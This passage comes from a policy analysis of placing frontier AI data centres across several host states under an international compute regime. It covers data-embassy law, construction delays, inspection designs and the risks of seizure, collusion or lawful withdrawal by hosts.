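A host can also gain power without seizing anything. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could use American dependence on their data centres as leverage in diplomatic disputes, since moving the centres would be expensive. For example, a host could raise the price of electricity or delay inspectors' visas. A small state with a tenth of the world's frontier compute would no longer be a minor power, even if its army were weak.

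Military defence would still matter if a site were attacked. Brookings argues that no agreement with a host can guarantee a data centre's physical safety. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. A neutral state that invited a great power to defend its sites would soon stop looking neutral.

### Data centres under another state's law

Some governments are trying to separate a data centre's location from the law that applies inside it. In a digital embassy, or data embassy, a guest state's data and computing stay under its own law even though the machines are in another country, the host state. Estonia pioneered the idea after large cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much it depended on its digital services.

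In May 2026 the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) set out a framework for such arrangements, which it wants governments to use as a starting point for negotiations. The parties have to build trust in five areas:

- political commitment that outlasts a change of government;
- the legal basis, including immunities and the settlement of disputes;
- rules on who may see which data;
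- technical safeguards, such as separating the guest's work from everyone else's;
- operating rules, including audits and rehearsals for emergencies.

The framework distinguishes two legal routes. Two governments can sign a treaty, as Estonia and Luxembourg did. This gives strong protection, similar to that of a diplomatic mission. Alternatively, the host can pass a law that lets foreign law apply in certain data centres, as Bahrain did. This route is faster because the governments do not have to negotiate a full treaty.

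Saudi Arabia published a draft law of the second kind, the Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. *A new framework for data embassies*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, describes three types of hub. A private hub would hold only a guest state's data, under that state's law. An extended hub would also let companies offer services there. In a virtual hub, a private provider would host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the parties designate. The law is still a draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and despite its name it does not regulate AI.

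The attraction for a compute regime is that a guest state could control chips on foreign soil. Bloomberg suggested, according to EnterpriseAM, that the law could let the United States control computing power in Saudi Arabia to keep advanced military AI from reaching China through Saudi companies. But this would also make a share cap easier to evade. A 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia, the size Nvidia and the Saudi company Humain have planned, would house about 450,000 H100-equivalents. If it were an American digital embassy, a territorial count would assign it to Saudi Arabia even though the United States made the rules inside. Negotiators would need to count such a site toward the guest's share or put it under the regime's own body rather than any one state.

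A guest state whose immunity gives it the right to refuse entry to the host's police may also try to keep out inspectors, so the regime would have to obtain its consent to inspections before any chips arrive.

### What legal status is worth against force

The Estonian agreement shows how much legal protection a host state can give. Its full text is in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament. Nobody acting for Luxembourg, including the army and police, may enter the premises without Estonia's approval. Courts cannot order a search or take the equipment, and Luxembourg must protect the site to the same standard as its own.

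Three details would cause trouble for a compute regime. The agreement presumes Estonia's approval in a fire or other emergency, so a host could enter on the pretext of a fire, as described earlier. The immunities cover premises, equipment and data but not people, so a court could still give orders to the staff. Disputes that the governments cannot settle go to three arbitrators. Each government has two months to appoint one, and if the tribunal is still incomplete after three months, either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill the vacancies. In three months, a host that had seized 2 million H100-equivalents could complete about 15 runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

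The older law on embassies does not help either. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the data centre is not an embassy and that the Vienna Convention of 1961, which protects diplomatic missions, does not apply to it. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* reports that Swiss and Malaysian officials have discussed a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" at Davos. Even a real embassy has only as much protection as its host allows. Within six weeks of militants taking the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but Iran held them until January 1981.

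Estonia also has much less to lose than the owner of a data centre full of AI chips. It can encrypt its records and keep another copy at home, so a thief would gain little and do little harm. Chips, by contrast, work for whoever has them, and their owner has no spare copy.

Legal status still helps against hosts that want to stay within the law. It stops a judge, a tax office or a new minister from taking control by an ordinary order, which may be a more common danger than seizure by soldiers. It also makes a violation easier to recognise, because if the treaty forbids all entry without approval and requires operators to switch off the chips before firefighters go in, the other parties do not have to debate whether a raid was justified.

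### Power, building time and security

A regime that wants several hosts has to wait for them to build. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They estimated how long each country takes to get from project approval to the first working chips:

| Country | Months to first operation |
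|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These figures exclude site selection and early planning, and reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. They are averages of two scenarios, one with a grid connection and one with temporary gas turbines on site. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI started the first phase of its campus in Abilene, Texas, within 13 months.

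Delay was by far the most expensive of the external problems the study considered. A year's delay would cost a US data centre of this size $543 million, more than 5% of its lifetime value, and 18 months would cost $877 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. This is because chips and other computing equipment make up most of the capital cost and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour saves little.

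MacAskill's plan looks expensive on these numbers, because the United Kingdom, South Korea and Germany are among its founding members. If the half outside the United States needed five gigawatts and opened 18 months late, scaling up the American estimate gives a loss of about $44 billion. A government that wants slower AI might welcome the delay, but the owners would want compensation. If the American half opened on time, the United States would also host all the new compute for those 18 months. The parties could prevent that by making the American sites wait, which would cost about as much again.

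Governments might shorten the delays if they treated the sites as a priority. MacAskill points out that they could commission power stations, waive environmental rules and redirect electricity. But progress has often been slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that more than half of South Korea's recent power upgrades were late, and that one major transmission line was eight years behind schedule. More than a year after the European Union announced its gigafactories, no construction had begun.

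Security is a reason against building in the UAE, the fastest country on the list, because it is within range of Iranian drones. The study estimates that if war delayed construction there by a year and raised insurance and building costs, but the data centre itself was not hit, it would be worth 7.8% less than one in the United States. The UAE would then drop from first place to sixth.

The type of work also affects which hosts are suitable. Brookings notes that training can take place far from users, whereas inference benefits from being nearby because it has to answer them quickly. A regime can therefore choose hosts for its large training sites by their power supply and security, but it has much less freedom in placing the sites that serve customers.

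### Four designs for 10 million chips

The table compares four ways to arrange 10 million H100-equivalents. The inspector numbers follow the earlier assumption of ten resident inspectors per site, plus one for every 10,000 chips.

| Design | Sites to inspect | Share one host could seize | Expected effect on racing | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sites, one host | 10 (about 1,100 inspectors) | 100% | Little relief: other states would probably prepare projects of their own | Whether they would trust a remote shut-off against the host |
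| Ten sites, five equal hosts | 10 (about 1,100 inspectors) | 20% | Probably the strongest brake: no host outweighs the others, and all can check each other | Whether equality calms the hosts or makes a close race more tempting |
| A thousand sites, five equal hosts | 1,000 (about 11,000 inspectors) | 20% | Similar balance, but more suspicion of cheating | How well developers can train one model across many small sites |
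| A hundred existing sites, three-quarters of compute in one state | 100 (about 2,000 inspectors) | 75% | Slows declared runs soon, but leaves the other states trying to catch up | Whether China would accept it, even as a temporary step |

Ten sites split evenly among five states cost no more to inspect than ten sites in one state, and each host could seize only a fifth of the compute. The advantage of a single host is that the leading state might agree to it.

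The choice between ten sites and a thousand depends on how well a host state could train one model across many sites. A host with 200 small sites has the same 2 million chips as a host with two large ones. If it can combine the small sites without much loss, it finishes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six days, as it would with two large sites, and the extra 990 sites only make inspection harder. If it cannot, each site of 10,000 chips would need more than three years for the run, so small sites would offer real protection against seizure.

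Monitoring existing sites is the only one of the four designs that requires no construction, so a regime would probably begin there. It could then move towards five equal hosts as chips wear out. Owners replace AI chips every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If the regime held the total at 10 million chips and sent every replacement to the other four hosts, the leading state would fall from 7.5 million chips to 2 million in 2.2 to 4.4 years, assuming its chips retired at a steady rate. The slower hosts need about that long to build. In practice the shift would start more slowly, because most AI chips are less than two years old.

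### Three hard cases for ten sites in five states

If two of the five hosts acted together, their 4 million chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2.9 days. The other three could finish it in 1.9 days, but only if they trained together. Some pairs are more likely to cooperate than others. If the United States and the UAE were both hosts and American companies owned the chips in both, Washington would have a strong influence over 40% of the compute even if the two governments had no agreement to act together.

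The parties could respond by putting each of the ten sites in a different state. Any two hosts would then have 20% of the compute, and inspectors would still have ten sites to visit, but the regime would need ten access agreements instead of five. The threshold for a remote shut-off also matters. If 30% of members can switch off a site, as the IOCCR plan proposes, two of five hosts could disable everyone else's chips while trying to defeat the switches on their own chips. Requiring three of the five to agree would prevent that and still let the other three act against the pair.

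**One host leaves lawfully.** States seldom sign treaties they cannot leave, and a host that gives proper notice breaks no rule. The guest's protection then depends on the length of the notice. The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg requires 24 months. Under the Saudi draft, the Council of Ministers could end an arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, and the guest's privileges would then last for an agreed period or up to 120 days. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* lists diplomatic issues as another possible ground. Carnegie estimates that even the fastest country needs 22 months to build a replacement site, so 120 days is far too short.

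The treaty also has to settle what happens to the chips. Luxembourg may hand Estonia's equipment over only to Estonia, which works because Estonia owns it. If the departing host's own companies owned the 2 million chips, they could keep them and start a training run on the day the inspectors left. An international body or the other members would have to own the chips and have the right to remove them during the notice period. If that period were 24 months, they would have to remove about 83,000 chips a month. Brookings points out that standalone chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, which would also make them easier to remove.

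The departing host's chips would also have to be moved. If the other four hosts took equal numbers, each would then have 2.5 million, or 25% of the total. A treaty with five hosts should therefore cap each host's share at 25%, because under a 20% cap one lawful departure would put all the remaining hosts in breach. It should also require each host to keep about half a gigawatt of power in reserve for the extra chips.

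**Training moves to sites below the counted size.** Suppose the regime counts only sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hundred sites just below that size, working together with no loss of efficiency, could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days, and their nearly one million chips would not count toward any host state's share. If the treaty instead banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a single site of 1,000 chips could break the ban in 12 days.

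A regime cannot simply forbid small sites, because customers need inference near them. The World Economic Forum reports that inference is already shifting to distributed sites, partly to keep sensitive data local. If small sites held 2 million chips, they would hold as many as one host state. The state with the most of these chips would have a reserve not counted in the balance among the ten large sites.

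MacAskill's draft limits the training run wherever the chips are, which avoids the problem of site size. That is the better rule, but inspectors can enforce it only if they know about the small sites. The parties would therefore have to register the chips at those sites, count them toward each state's share, and limit the speed of the connections between the sites.
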